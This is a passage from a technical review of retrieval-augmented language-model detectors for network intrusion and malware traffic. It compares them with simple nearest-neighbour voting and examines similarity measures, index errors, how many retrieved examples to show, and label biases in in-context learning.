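| Llama-3-8B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

With retrieval, Qwen3-32B found 99% of the flows in the average class of USTC-2016. Since it scored close to zero without retrieval, the correct label must nearly always have been among the retrieved records. Llama-3-8B missed about a third of the flows when given the same records.

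Llama-3-8B's precision on USTC-2016 was 0.99, which suggests that it rarely mistook one malware family for another, since such errors would have lowered the precision of the wrongly chosen family. For the flows it missed, it more likely answered "novel", which the prompt allows, or gave no valid label. Either way, the model probably had the right label in its prompt and did not use it.

Luo and colleagues attribute the differences to model size, saying larger models interpret the evidence better. Size explains only part of the differences. Qwen3-8B did much better than Llama-3-8B, which is the same size, and it also beat the 34-billion-parameter Yi model on USTC-2016. Luo and colleagues also conclude that MalRAG doesn't depend on a particular model, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.38.

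The MalRAG paper doesn't report a vote over the retrieved neighbours' labels, although the program already has most of the steps needed for one. It ranks stored flows by distance and discards any that lie unusually far away for their class and protocol. A vote could use the labels that remain and return "novel" when none remain. It would first have to rescale the distances, because MalRAG measures those between payloads and those between packet timings on different scales. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether Qwen3-32B improves on the retrieved labels or only matches their accuracy.

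### Clues in other traffic studies

Apurba and colleagues don't report a vote either, but they do report the hit rate at *k* = 1, which is the share of queries whose nearest record has the correct label. This equals the accuracy of a program that copies that label. In their 200-flow test it was 17.5%, or 35 correct flows. The full system, with Mistral 7B reading five records, got about 30 right, so copying one label would have been at least as good.

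Raising *k* from one to five lifted the hit rate only from 17.5% to 19%, so when the nearest record had the wrong label, the next four nearly always did too. The neighbours probably shared the same wrong label, which a vote cannot correct. A model could in principle still give the right label, but Mistral rarely did.

Voting would also be much faster, since the language model takes up nearly all of the system's running time. Handling one flow at a time, the graphics card in Apurba and colleagues' test could classify about 2.1 million flows a day by voting and about 45,000 with the model. They describe enterprise networks as processing millions of flows a day.

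Sudasinghe and colleagues tested the model on ten attack types that it never trained on. For 63.3% of flows, at least one of the three retrieved records had the correct label, but the model classified only 42.6% of all flows correctly. So for at least a fifth of flows, the correct label was in the prompt and the model chose something else.

A vote would also have misclassified some of those flows, because one correct label among three can easily be outvoted. The hit rate is the highest score a vote could reach, and its actual score could be well below that. In the paper's sample prompt, the list of possible classes contains only the two labels that appear among the retrieved records. Two of the three records are ping sweeps, which probe a range of addresses to find active machines. The model answers "recon ping sweep", as a majority vote would. If the other prompts followed this pattern,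 the model was only choosing among the retrieved records' labels, as a vote does.

*Rethinking On-Device LLM Reasoning* (2026), which covers the detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks, needs a different baseline. Its retrievers include a small neural network and XGBoost, which learn from labelled traffic and so are already classifiers. The language model's answers should be compared with the predictions of these retrievers, because the model may only be repeating them.

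The rule-based system of Islam and Dina leaves more for the model to do. It retrieves at most one rule per class, so each label appears only once and a majority vote always ties. The useful information is how similar each rule is to the flow and which of the rule's conditions the flow meets.

Islam and Dina used one model, Llama 3.1, to build the rules and then gave the same frozen collection to three models. The macro F1 scores were:

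| | NF-BoT-IoT (five classes) | NF-ToN-IoT (ten classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The largest model, Phi-4, was the worst on one dataset and the best on the other. Its performance also depended heavily on how the evidence was presented. Phi-4 scored 0.15 on NF-ToN-IoT with the earlier MA-IDS design, which retrieves a single lesson in free prose, and 0.88 with up to five rules that state numerical conditions. The two designs differ in both the number and the form of the rules, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

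Even here, a program could classify the flow without the model by counting how many conditions of each retrieved rule the flow meets and picking the class with the best match. Islam and Dina don't report that baseline, so how much the model contributes to the 0.88 is unknown.

### A parallel from software security

One security study compares using retrieved labels alone with using them plus a language model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Trad and Chehab (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash pieces of vulnerable code and asked which of four types of flaw each contained. A piece could have several flaws.

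Their retrieval-only method output every label that appeared on any of the *k* nearest examples. With ten examples, its F1 score was 0.60, against 0.71 for Gemini with the same number of retrieved examples. This is a weak baseline because it never drops a label, so it lists almost every flaw as *k* grows. With ten examples, its recall was 98% and its precision 43%. A majority vote would keep only the flaws that most of the examples share.

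The comparison is fairer with a single neighbour, where listing all labels and voting are the same thing. These are the shares of code samples for which each method named exactly the right set of flaws:

| | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Gemini, no examples | 17.4% |
| Gemini, ten random examples | 38.9% |
| Labels of the single nearest example | 41.8% |
| Labels of the ten nearest examples, combined | 4.6% |
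| Gemini, ten nearest examples | 48.6% |
| Gemini, twenty nearest examples | 52.6% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 84.8% |

Copying the labels of one similar example did better than Gemini given ten random examples. Adding Gemini to good retrieval gained another 7 to 11 points, though a vote over ten or twenty neighbours might have narrowed that gap. CodeBERT, a much smaller model that Trad and Chehab trained on the labelled code, did far better than both.

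Code is also a favourable case for a language model, because training data includes huge amounts of it. Gemini had an F1 of 0.36 with no examples. Much less of a model's training applies to a list of byte counts, so I expect a smaller gain on flow records.

### Would a stronger model change the answer?

Most of the models above are small or old. Two 2026 studies tested frontier models, the most capable available, on tabular data, but neither used retrieval.

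In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) put whole tables of labelled records into a prompt and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to label new records in one pass, without tools. They excluded the datasets they found the model had memorised. On the remaining 11, the model scored about 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always giving the most common label and 1 means matching the best conventional classifier.

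They then varied the number of columns, replacing the original features with random mixtures of them. Eight conventional methods held steady or improved as the number of columns grew. The language model got worse, and with about 16 or more columns it did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common label. Flow records in the studies above have between 14 and 77 numerical features. But random mixtures remove the meaning of each column, so a model that can use the meaning of "packets out" might do better on real flows.

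On two-dimensional data, where the model worked well, its predictions agreed with those of simple distance-based classifiers up to 91.6% of the time. A nearest-neighbour vote was one of the closest matches. In another test, Garnelo and Czarnecki hid the correct label in one of up to 60 columns, and the model found and copied it almost perfectly.

These results suggest why retrieval helps so much. Comparing records across many columns is hard for a language model, and the search program does that part. The model only has to copy a label, which it does well, but a simple vote among the labels of the nearest records can do that too.

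The second study, Visa's *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), tested whether frontier models could pick out a rare class of payment among 10,000 transactions without being given examples. It measured recall at the undisclosed false-positive rate that Visa uses in its own tests. Every frontier model scored 0.00%, while Visa's existing system reached 37.5% on a larger test set. Newer models were generally better at the task overall, but they still rated the wrong transactions as most suspicious, and recall at a strict threshold depends only on those top-rated transactions.

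A language model can learn this task. Dou and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on billions of labelled payments, and it reached 38.3%, slightly above the existing system. The frontier models lacked experience of the data. Retrieval supplies a little of that experience, but no published test seems to compare a frontier model with a vote over the labels of the same retrieved flows. A frontier model could also write and run a conventional classifier if it had the tools, but neither study allowed this.

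### What a model can do that a vote can't

The best case for using a language model is when a single distance can't summarise the evidence. In MalRAG, the nearest flows by payload, packet length and timing may belong to different malware families, and MalRAG prompts the model to rely less on any measure that gives poor matches. A vote among the nearest flows would need a fixed rule for every such conflict. Wang and colleagues found gains where the labels of the nearest records were evenly split, which suggests that a good model can sometimes resolve a conflict, although their records had only one kind of distance.

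The language model can also add something when a detector reads the content of a web request instead of a flow summary, because language models already know a lot about such text. In *RAVEN* (2026), a model without retrieval did as well as one with it on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in visitors' browsers. Retrieval helped on SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a request, and on a less familiar attack against web page templates. When the search finds nothing useful, a model can still use what it learned in training, which a vote over the retrieved labels can't do.

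For some questions there is no label to vote on. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) includes a scenario with 3,694 log entries from several sources, in which the task is to work out which machine was infected, who was using it and which servers the attackers controlled. Alerts from the signature-based program Suricata identified the machine and the servers but not the user, and gave a recall of 40%. Models without retrieval did about as badly because most of the logs didn't fit in the prompt. Language models are suited to combining information from several sources, but they don't always do it reliably. OpenAI's GPT models confused the computer's name with the user's account name with or without retrieval.

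The language model can also write explanations. In *CyberRAG* (2025), GPT-4 rated explanations of attacks from 1 to 5 and gave higher ratings to those that models wrote with retrieved material. The best average was 4.9. But a rating from another language model measures only how complete and well grounded the text seems. In the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote before its answers, Garnelo and Czarnecki found some statements that it was going to guess and some rules that its predictions didn't follow.

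The list of neighbours, with their labels, distances and weights, is a cruder explanation of a vote, but it is always accurate. A language model could turn that list into readable prose for an analyst without influencing the verdict.

An operator could also let the vote decide most flows and call the model only when the neighbours disagree. If they disagreed on one flow in twenty, the average time per flow would fall from 1.9 seconds to about 0.13, based on Apurba and colleagues' timings. Islam and Dina suggest a similar arrangement, in which a lightweight detector filters the traffic before it reaches their system. Based on Wang and colleagues' results, flows whose neighbours are all distant should probably go to a person instead of the model, even if the neighbours' labels conflict.

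## How should the similarity of two flows be measured?

The similarity measure determines which records count as neighbours, so it limits the accuracy of the whole detector, whether a vote or a language model chooses the label. If no neighbour has the correct label, a vote will be wrong, and a language model must rely on its own knowledge of traffic, which is usually poor.

### How the hit rate limits accuracy

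Let *h* be the hit rate, the share of queries for which at least one retrieved record has the correct label. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on those queries and *b* its accuracy on the others. Every query belongs to one group or the other, so:

accuracy = h × a + (1 − h) × b

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time when it has a correct record in view and 10% of the time when it doesn't, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. With a hit rate of 0.90, accuracy is 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865. With a hit rate of 0.19, it is about 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. This table adds a weaker model, which is right only 75% of the time with a correct record in view:

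| Hit rate | Accuracy, weaker model (a = 0.75) | Accuracy, stronger model (a = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The stronger model adds 18 points when retrieval is good but about four when the hit rate is 0.19. At that hit rate, even a model that always used a correct record perfectly would reach only 0.27.

The values of *a* and *b* also depend on the search. One correct record among four wrong ones is harder to use than five correct ones, and a model that relies on five wrong records can do worse than guessing. In the test by Sudasinghe and colleagues, the hit rate was 63.3% and accuracy was 42.6%. If the model chose only among the retrieved labels, *b* was zero and *a* was about 0.67.

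The hit rate also rises with *k* even if the search picks records at random. If a corpus has ten equally common classes, *k* random records include the correct class with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which is 10% for one record, 41% for five and practically 100% for 200. The perfect score in *Few-Shot Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, with 200 examples in the prompt, is therefore weak evidence that its text embeddings find similar flows.

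Islam and Dina avoid much of the problem by retrieving at most one rule per class. When there are five classes and up to five rules are retrieved, the correct class can be among those retrieved almost regardless of the similarity measure. With ten classes, picking five at random would include the correct one half the time.

### A search that does worse than random draws

Apurba and colleagues' system, RAG-IDS, has a corpus with 200 records for each of ten classes, so its hit rates are easy to compare with chance:

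| Records retrieved | RAG-IDS hit rate | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 18% | 27% |
| 5 | 19% | 41% |

The nearest record is right more often than a random one, so the similarity measure carries some information about the label. But retrieving five records instead of one adds only three hits in 200 queries, while random draws would add about 60. When the nearest record has the wrong label, the other four therefore usually share it.

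The system's predictions are also concentrated in a few classes. In the same 200-flow test, Apurba and colleagues report an F1 of zero for five of the ten classes, including worms and denial of service, 0.55 for benign traffic, and at most 0.30 for any other class. They attribute this to flows of different classes having overlapping embeddings.

The synthetic records probably make this worse. A record interpolated between two real worm flows lies close to both, and to other records interpolated from the same pair. A search that reaches such a cluster returns five nearly identical flows.

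### What happens to numbers in a sentence

RAG-IDS searches over text, so its template writes each flow as a line beginning "Network flow: Duration=", followed by the other fields and their values. The line has 18 fields, so most of the 77 statistics the system starts with never reach the search or the language model. BGE-M3, a general-purpose text model, then turns the line into an embedding.

Text models learn from ordinary writing split into fragments, and a number such as 1980 may become one fragment or several. The model may have learned something about the size of numbers, but this process does not guarantee that it will place 1980 closer to 2060 than to 19800, which starts with the same four digits. For a traffic detector, flows with values of 1980 and 2060 are almost the same, while 19800 is ten times as large as 1980.

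The template causes another problem, because the field names are the same in every record. Imagine that each embedding is the sum of a shared part, due to the template, and a smaller part due to the numbers. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for embeddings, compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. If the shared part has length 1, the individual parts have length *s*, and the individual parts are unrelated to each other and to the shared part, then:

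cosine similarity = 1 / (1 + s²)

With *s* = 0.17, two records can have a similarity of 0.97 even if their numbers have nothing in common.

RAG-IDS operates in about this range. To test a filter for retrieved records, Apurba and colleagues derived a minimum similarity of 0.9718 from how close held-out flows were to their fifth-nearest record. Near neighbours should be similar, so a high value alone isn't a fault. But the hit rate was 19%, so most of these very similar records had the wrong label.

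Filtering by text similarity lowered macro F1 from 0.26 to 0.19. The filter took the top 20 candidates, used those above the cut-off first and filled any gaps from the rest of the list. In this test, 1% of the corpus had been tampered with, which had no effect on the score by itself. This is a single run, but it suggests that higher text similarity did not indicate better evidence.

An earlier attempt set the cut-off from the similarity between each corpus record and its nearest neighbour in the corpus. The resulting cut-off was 0.9943, which no held-out flow reached. Apurba and colleagues attribute the high value to near-duplicates among the synthetic records, which resembled one another more closely than any real test flow resembled them.

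RAG-IDS also runs a keyword search, BM25, and merges its ranking with the one from the embeddings. Keyword search scores a record by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. That works well for names and error codes, but it treats 14 and 15 as different words, no more alike than 14 and 9,000. Values printed to four decimal places will rarely match, except for common ones such as zero. Apurba and colleagues don't report results for either search on its own, so we can't tell which one does more harm.

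Information may also be lost before the search begins. They describe scaling the statistics and then writing them out, with packet counts as whole numbers. If the template receives scaled counts, many different values would round to the same number.

### Measuring distance on the numbers themselves

The obvious alternative is to skip the text and compare the numbers. The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, which squares the difference in each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Used on raw flow records, it goes wrong in a different way. Here is a new flow with two invented records from a corpus:

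| | New flow | Record A (password guessing) | Record B (benign, idle session) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 48 |
| Packets out | 14 | 15 | 40 |
| Bytes out | 1,980 | 2,060 | 1,990 |
| Distance, raw values | | 80.0 | 53.7 |
| Distance, scaled values | | 0.04 | 2.52 |

On raw values, record B is closer to the new flow than record A, even though A is nearly identical to the new flow and B lasted more than twenty times as long. A's squared distance is 0.04 + 1 + 6,400, so the 80-byte difference accounts for more than 99.9% of it. Recording the volume in kilobytes would make A the closer record, even though the traffic would be the same.

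The usual fix is to divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies. The last row assumes standard deviations of 20 seconds, 25 packets and 5,000 bytes. On that scale, an 80-byte difference is trivial and a 46-second difference is large.

Wang and colleagues use this approach and extend it to features that are categories instead of quantities:

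d(x, z) = √( Σ (x̃ⱼ − z̃ⱼ)² over numerical features + number of categorical features that differ )

The tildes mark standardised values. A mismatch in a categorical feature, such as TCP against UDP, adds as much to the squared sum as a difference of one standard deviation in a numerical feature. The averages and standard deviations come from the corpus alone, so the test records do not affect the scale.

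Adapting this to traffic takes some care because Wang and colleagues treat whole-number features as categories only if they have at most 20 different values. Port numbers have thousands, so their rule would treat a port as a quantity. Port 443, used for encrypted web traffic, would count as almost the same as port 445, used for Windows file sharing.

Traffic volumes are also extremely uneven. One enormous download can inflate the standard deviation so much that scaling by it makes all ordinary flows look alike. Apurba and colleagues instead scale by the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), which a few huge flows barely affect. The huge flows still get huge scaled values, so byte counts can still dominate the comparison when the query is a large flow. Taking logarithms first helps with both problems, because the gap between 2,000 and 4,000 bytes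 then equals the gap between 2 million and 4 million.

Standardising also gives every column the same weight, whether or not it helps to tell attacks apart. If ten columns all reflect the size of a flow, size counts ten times. *FlowXpert* (Zha, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with CICFlowMeter, the program that produces many of the flow records in this literature. CICFlowMeter relies heavily on features based on time and length, which makes the data very sparse, with many values equal to zero. Two unrelated flows can look alike because they share the same zeros.

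### Text against numbers on the same records

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by running both kinds of search on their 19 tabular datasets. For the text search, they wrote each record as a list of feature names and values and embedded it with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The query came with an instruction to find records with similar feature values. Everything else stayed the same, with eight neighbours for each test record and three random splits of the data. These are the mean accuracies with the full corpus:

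| | Search by feature distance | Search by text embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-weighted vote | 85.8% | 69.9% | 15.9 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 68.5% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.6% | 58.4% | 24.2 points |

Based on the class counts of these public datasets, always giving the most common label would score about 66% on average. With text embeddings, the vote beat that baseline by only about four points, and Qwen3 8B scored below it.

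The vote and Qwen3 8B did better with feature distance than with text embeddings on all 19 datasets, and Gemma 3 12B did better on 18. On the other, a software-defect dataset, Gemma scored 2.2 points higher with text embeddings.

Adding records helped much less with text embeddings than with feature distance, which is more worrying for anyone who chose retrieval for easy maintenance. Growing the corpus from 16 records to the full training set raised the vote's accuracy from 73.0% to 85.8% with feature distance, but only from 67.8% to 69.9% with text embeddings. Qwen3 8B's accuracy with text embeddings fell from 60.1% to 58.4%. An operator who labels new examples and adds them to such a corpus gains little, because the search doesn't retrieve the relevant ones.

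This is strong evidence against using an off-the-shelf text model for numerical records, but the test covered only one embedding model and one way of writing the records, and it didn't include network traffic. Flow records consist almost entirely of numbers, so I see no reason to expect text embeddings to do much better on them, and the hit rates of RAG-IDS are consistent with this. Running a scaled feature search over the same 2,000 records would be an easy check, but Apurba and colleagues didn't do it.

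Some text-based systems still score well. Retrieved rules raised the macro F1 of Islam and Dina's three small models from between 0.02 and 0.12 to at least 0.70. But in their system, the text search only proposes candidate rules, and ordinary arithmetic checks the numbers. This combination seems more promising than text similarity alone.

### Distances designed for traffic

MalRAG, the system by Luo and colleagues, extends the numerical approach by searching three "views" of a flow separately: payload, packet lengths and timing. The distance measure depends on the view. These searches need the recorded packets as well as a summary of the flow.

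MalRAG cuts each payload to a fixed number of bytes and compares two payloads by Hamming distance, the share of positions at which they differ. For example, the byte sequences 64 31 3a 61 and 64 31 3b 61 differ in one position out of four, so their distance is 0.25.

This measure suits malware whose messages always have the same header, but it is otherwise fragile. One extra byte at the start shifts everything after it, and the two payloads may then differ almost everywhere. Encrypted data looks random, so in encrypted flows only the unencrypted opening messages can match. Luo and colleagues scramble the identifiers first, citing research showing that classifiers can rely on payload cues that don't carry over to other datasets.

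MalRAG uses Euclidean distance for the packet-length and timing views. Like Hamming distance, this compares two sequences position by position, so a delay of one packet makes similar flows look different. To capture repeating patterns, MalRAG also converts each sequence into a frequency vector. It cuts the sequence into frames of equal length and applies a Fourier transform to each, which expresses the frame as a sum of regular waves. It then keeps the strengths of the waves in the first half of the spectrum and averages them over the frames.

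For an example with a frame of four packets, take one flow with lengths 500, 100, 100, 100 and another with lengths 100, 500, 100, 100. Both contain one large packet and three small ones, in a different order. The first two wave strengths are:

- First flow: 500 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 800, and |500 − 100i − 100 + 100i| = 400
- Second flow: 100 + 500 + 100 + 100 = 800, and |100 − 500i − 100 + 100i| = 400

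The Euclidean distance between the original sequences is about 566, but between the frequency vectors it is zero. Comparing frequency vectors helps with malware that contacts its controller at regular intervals, since the pattern matters more than where the recording starts. It also discards information about order, which sometimes separates two families. MalRAG stores both versions. Luo and colleagues describe the distance as a comparison of spectra but don't specify how much the original sequences contribute to it.

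MalRAG searches each view separately, so it never adds bytes to seconds and avoids the problem in the table of records A and B. The problem can still occur within a view. The first wave strength is the sum of the values in the frame and is usually the largest, so the overall volume may outweigh the rhythm.

Before computing any distance, MalRAG narrows the corpus to flows with the same protocol as the query. If the corpus has flows with the same detailed label, such as TCP with TLS 1.2 encryption, MalRAG searches only those. Otherwise it searches flows in the broader category, such as TCP.

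The filter removes comparisons that make little sense, but it can also exclude good matches. Suppose a malware family switches from TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.3, and the corpus contains some unrelated TLS 1.3 flows. The search would then cover only the TLS 1.3 flows and miss the family's older records.

Luo and colleagues justify their measures with plots in which malware families from CTU-13 form tight, separate clusters by payload and by packet length. They drew the plots with t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two. It preserves which points are neighbours fairly well but can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. The near-perfect scores with retrieval are better evidence that the measures find the right records. However, the component tests switch off all three views together, so they don't show how much each one contributes.

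With flow statistics alone, MalRAG reaches an F1 of 0.87 on CTU-13, two to six points below its scores with packet data. This suggests that the many organisations that keep only flow statistics would lose little, at least on these malware families. Luo and colleagues think that better scaling, feature weighting or a learned distance could improve the result.

### Letting a network learn the distance

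A researcher can train a neural network to produce embeddings for traffic instead of designing a distance by hand. A common method is to train it on pairs of labelled flows so that the embeddings of flows in the same class move closer together and those of flows in different classes move apart. The network can then learn which features matter and how to scale them.

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani (2025), describes RLFE-IDS, a 2025 system by Xuewei Li and colleagues that compares flows by their embeddings. A custom network called FE-Net turns traffic data into vectors of 1,024 numbers that preserve the correlations between features. The system stores these vectors, retrieves the ones closest to a new flow and gives the associated records to ChatGLM3, an open language model. Li and colleagues tested it on four public datasets.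 The survey lists its accuracy as 98.0%, slightly below the 99.36% that a fine-tuned language model reached in the same work.

That is far above RAG-IDS, and it fits the idea that an embedding made for traffic retrieves better records than one made for text. But the figure is accuracy, not macro F1, so it may be high even if the system misses rare attacks. The survey also doesn't mention a vote over the same neighbours, and if FE-Net learned from attack labels, it may already have done most of the classification.

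A learned distance can also require the retraining that retrieval was meant to avoid. Adding a new attack type to the corpus doesn't change the embedding network. If the network never learned to separate that attack from ordinary traffic, it may place the attack's records among the benign ones, and the operator would have to retrain the network. A scaled feature distance is cruder but doesn't depend on which attacks were known when it was built.

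### What an approximate index can miss

Even with a good distance measure, the search may not return the true nearest records. An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. To save time, large systems often use an approximate index, which searches only part of the corpus. FAISS supports both exact and approximate search.

One common type of approximate index groups the stored vectors into cells and searches only the few cells whose centres are closest to the query. If a query lies near the edge of a cell, its nearest record may be in a neighbouring cell that the search skips. Another type links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows these links towards the query, but it can stop before reaching the best match. Some indexes also compress the vectors, which introduces small rounding errors. These errors matter more when records are nearly alike, as in templated text,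 where the similarity scores of a right and a wrong neighbour may differ only in the third decimal place and rounding can swap their order.

Missing a few neighbours is harmless when a class has thousands of near-copies, because the next one has the same label. It matters more for rare attacks. Five records of the same unusual attack will probably be in the same cell, so a search that skips that cell misses all five. The index's average error can be small even when its error on that attack is large.

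Suppose the hit rate is 0.90 with an exact search, each hit depends on a single record, and the index misses 5% of such records. The hit rate then falls to 0.855. By the formula, with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.10, accuracy falls from 0.865 to 0.827.

A detector that calls a language model on every flow usually does not need to take this risk. Comparing a query with a million vectors of 1,024 numbers takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary server can do in well under a second. In RAG-IDS, the search took 5 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time per flow. MalRAG computes the distance to every record that passes its protocol filter. An approximate index makes more sense when a vote handles most of the traffic and the search becomes the slow step.

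### Checking a distance before adding a model

A detector's builder can compare similarity measures without running a language model, by taking labelled flows that aren't in the corpus, searching with each measure, and counting how often the correct label appears in the results. At RAG-IDS's speeds, embedding and searching 200 flows would take about 8 seconds, compared with more than six minutes with the language model. The builder should compare each hit rate with that of random draws, and count hits separately for each class so that good results on common traffic don't hide a rare attack that the search never finds.

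The test flows need to be real and come from outside the corpus. The failed cut-off of 0.9943, for example, came from comparing a partly synthetic corpus with itself.

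## Which retrieved examples should the model see, and how many?

The search ranks stored flows by their similarity to the new one. The builder must then decide how many to copy into the prompt, which to leave out, what order to put them in, and whether to show raw records at all. The number varies widely among existing systems. MA-IDS shows the model one retrieved item, MalRAG shows up to 15, and the North Carolina A&T study with the perfect score used 200.

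### What more neighbours buy and cost

Any single neighbour may have the wrong label, and errors tend to cancel out when several neighbours vote. Suppose there are two classes and each neighbour has the correct label with the same probability, independently of the others. This is how often the majority is right:

| Neighbours | Each one right 70% of the time | Each one right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
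| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |

More neighbours help if the search usually finds the right class and hurt if it doesn't. Real neighbours aren't independent, though. In Apurba and colleagues' system, RAG-IDS, the next four records nearly always repeated the first one's mistake, so adding them made almost no difference.

Extra neighbours are also less similar to the new flow, which matters most for rare attacks. Suppose the corpus has only three records of some attack, and a new instance of it arrives. With *k* = 5, the three attack records outvote two benign ones, but with *k* = 7 or more, benign records are the majority. A distance-weighted vote raises the *k* at which this happens, but the language model often isn't given the distances.

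Showing the model more records also takes more computing time, because it has to process them for every flow. If a record takes 60 tokens, five records take 300 and 200 records take 12,000.

Tests on traffic have mostly used modest numbers of examples. Zong and colleagues gave their denial-of-service detector between 0 and 70 examples, and a fine-tuned model outperformed it above 40. Luo and colleagues varied *k* from 1 to 9 for each of MalRAG's three kinds of search. Performance rose steadily up to five, then flattened or fell slightly. They attribute the decline to weaker and redundant records.

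Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on general tabular data. With the full corpus, the accuracy of the distance-weighted vote rose 0.80 points when *k* went from four to eight, then fell 0.21 points when *k* went from eight to sixteen. Gemma 3 12B benefited from extra examples more consistently than Qwen3 8B.

The best evidence for using many more examples comes from text classification. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) tested small open models on recognising online promotion of illegal goods and services, such as drugs or gambling, with 0 to 128 randomly chosen examples. Most models stopped improving at about 32 examples when they only had to decide whether a message was illicit, but were still improving at 128 when they had to choose among 13 classes.

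A prompt needs more examples to show where each of 13 classes ends than to separate two. Choosing similar examples instead of random ones also helped, and with 13 classes it still helped when the prompt contained many examples. On the two-way question, going from 128 to 200 examples raised Mistral 7B's F1 only from 0.939 to 0.943, but lowered the false-positive rate from 7.3% to 5.8%.

Roszeitis and colleagues found that "few-shot" studies of intrusion detection use between one and 20 samples per class. With ten classes, 20 samples each would come to 200, so whether 200 is a lot depends on the number of classes.

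A long prompt is only useful if the model can find the relevant record in it. Wu and colleagues tested this by hiding an exact copy of the query, with its label, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Three of four models copied the right label almost every time, but Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate with the longest prompts. Finding the relevant record is harder with network traffic, because the best match is rarely identical to the query and the other retrieved records may look very much like it.

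### Dropping weak matches

A search with a fixed *k* returns *k* records even if nothing in the corpus is close. MalRAG therefore prunes the results. For each class, it measures how far apart the class's own records usually are, and it drops a neighbour that lies much farther than that from the new flow:

threshold = mean distance within the class + α × standard deviation of those distances

The number α sets how much variation the system tolerates. MalRAG calculates a separate threshold for each protocol and each kind of search.

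Suppose α is 1, so each class's threshold is its mean distance plus one standard deviation. Password-guessing flows are very similar to one another, with a mean distance of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so their threshold is 0.14. Port scans vary more, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so their threshold is 0.55. If a new flow is 0.20 from a password-guessing record and 0.50 from a port-scan record, MalRAG drops the password-guessing record and keeps the port-scan record, even though the port-scan record is farther away. This is reasonable because 0.20 is unusually far for password guessing and 0.50 is ordinary for a port scan.

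The rule works badly for very small classes. As Luo and colleagues write the formula, the average includes each record's distance to itself, which is zero. For a class with a single record, the mean and the standard deviation are both zero, so only an identical flow passes. If an operator added the first example of a new attack, MalRAG would almost always discard it.

Removing the pruning step lowered MalRAG's macro F1 by only 0.01 or 0.02. The two scores reported for the unchanged system on CTU-13 and DAPT-2020 differ by at least as much, so pruning may help, but these experiments can't establish that it does. There was probably little to prune, because a random split leaves most test flows with close matches in the corpus.

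### Labels that pull the model

A vote applies a fixed rule to its neighbours' labels, but a language model also reacts to features of the prompt that have nothing to do with the evidence. According to *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), Zhao and colleagues described three such tendencies in 2021. Models favour the label that appears most often in the examples, the label that appears last, and words that are common in ordinary text. A year later, Lu and colleagues changed only the order of the examples, and accuracy shifted by about 15% either way, according to *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025).

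Those experiments used older models, but some of the effects persist. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the same examples, the standard deviation of Mistral 7B's F1 on the two-way question was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. Most traffic detectors use few examples, so order matters more for them.

Wu and colleagues also grouped the same examples by label and tested both orders. The model flagged many more harmless messages when the illicit examples came last, next to the query, while putting the benign ones last led to fewer false alarms but risked missing illicit messages.

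Wang and colleagues list the nearest record first and put the new record after the last neighbour, so the weakest match sits closest to the question. If their models lean towards recent labels, this order gives the weakest match too much influence. Reversing the list would be an easy test, but they don't report one.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested how strongly repeated labels can override what a model knows. Six models had to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, which they could do almost perfectly without examples. Liu then put eight labelled examples in the prompt and asked about a dog. Qwen3-8B was right 86% of the time when the labels were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight were "cat", and never when all eight were. The other five models fell to between 0% and 12%.

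In one of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers still encoded the correct answer almost every time, but the later layers replaced it with the repeated label.

Liu also used nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words in the prompt and less than 0.2% on "dog". They apparently treated the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers. If a detector has ten classes and five examples, at least five classes have no example, and this tendency would make them hard to predict even if the instructions list them.

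The six models had not been trained to follow instructions, unlike the models in most detectors. Giving an instruction-tuned model its usual chat format reduced the effect, by an amount that varied between model families. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap between balanced and uniform labels was 18 points. For traffic, following unanimous neighbours is also usually correct. But if the search returns five examples with the same wrong label, a model with this tendency is unlikely to overrule them.

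**The wording of labels.** Balanced examples don't remove every bias. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports tests on pairs of labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". With eight examples that alternated between the two labels, Llama 3 still collapsed towards one label on 13 of 18 pairs, and Qwen3.5 did so on 7 of 20. Adding more examples slowly corrected the bias in Llama 3, but left it in place in some models and reversed it in another.

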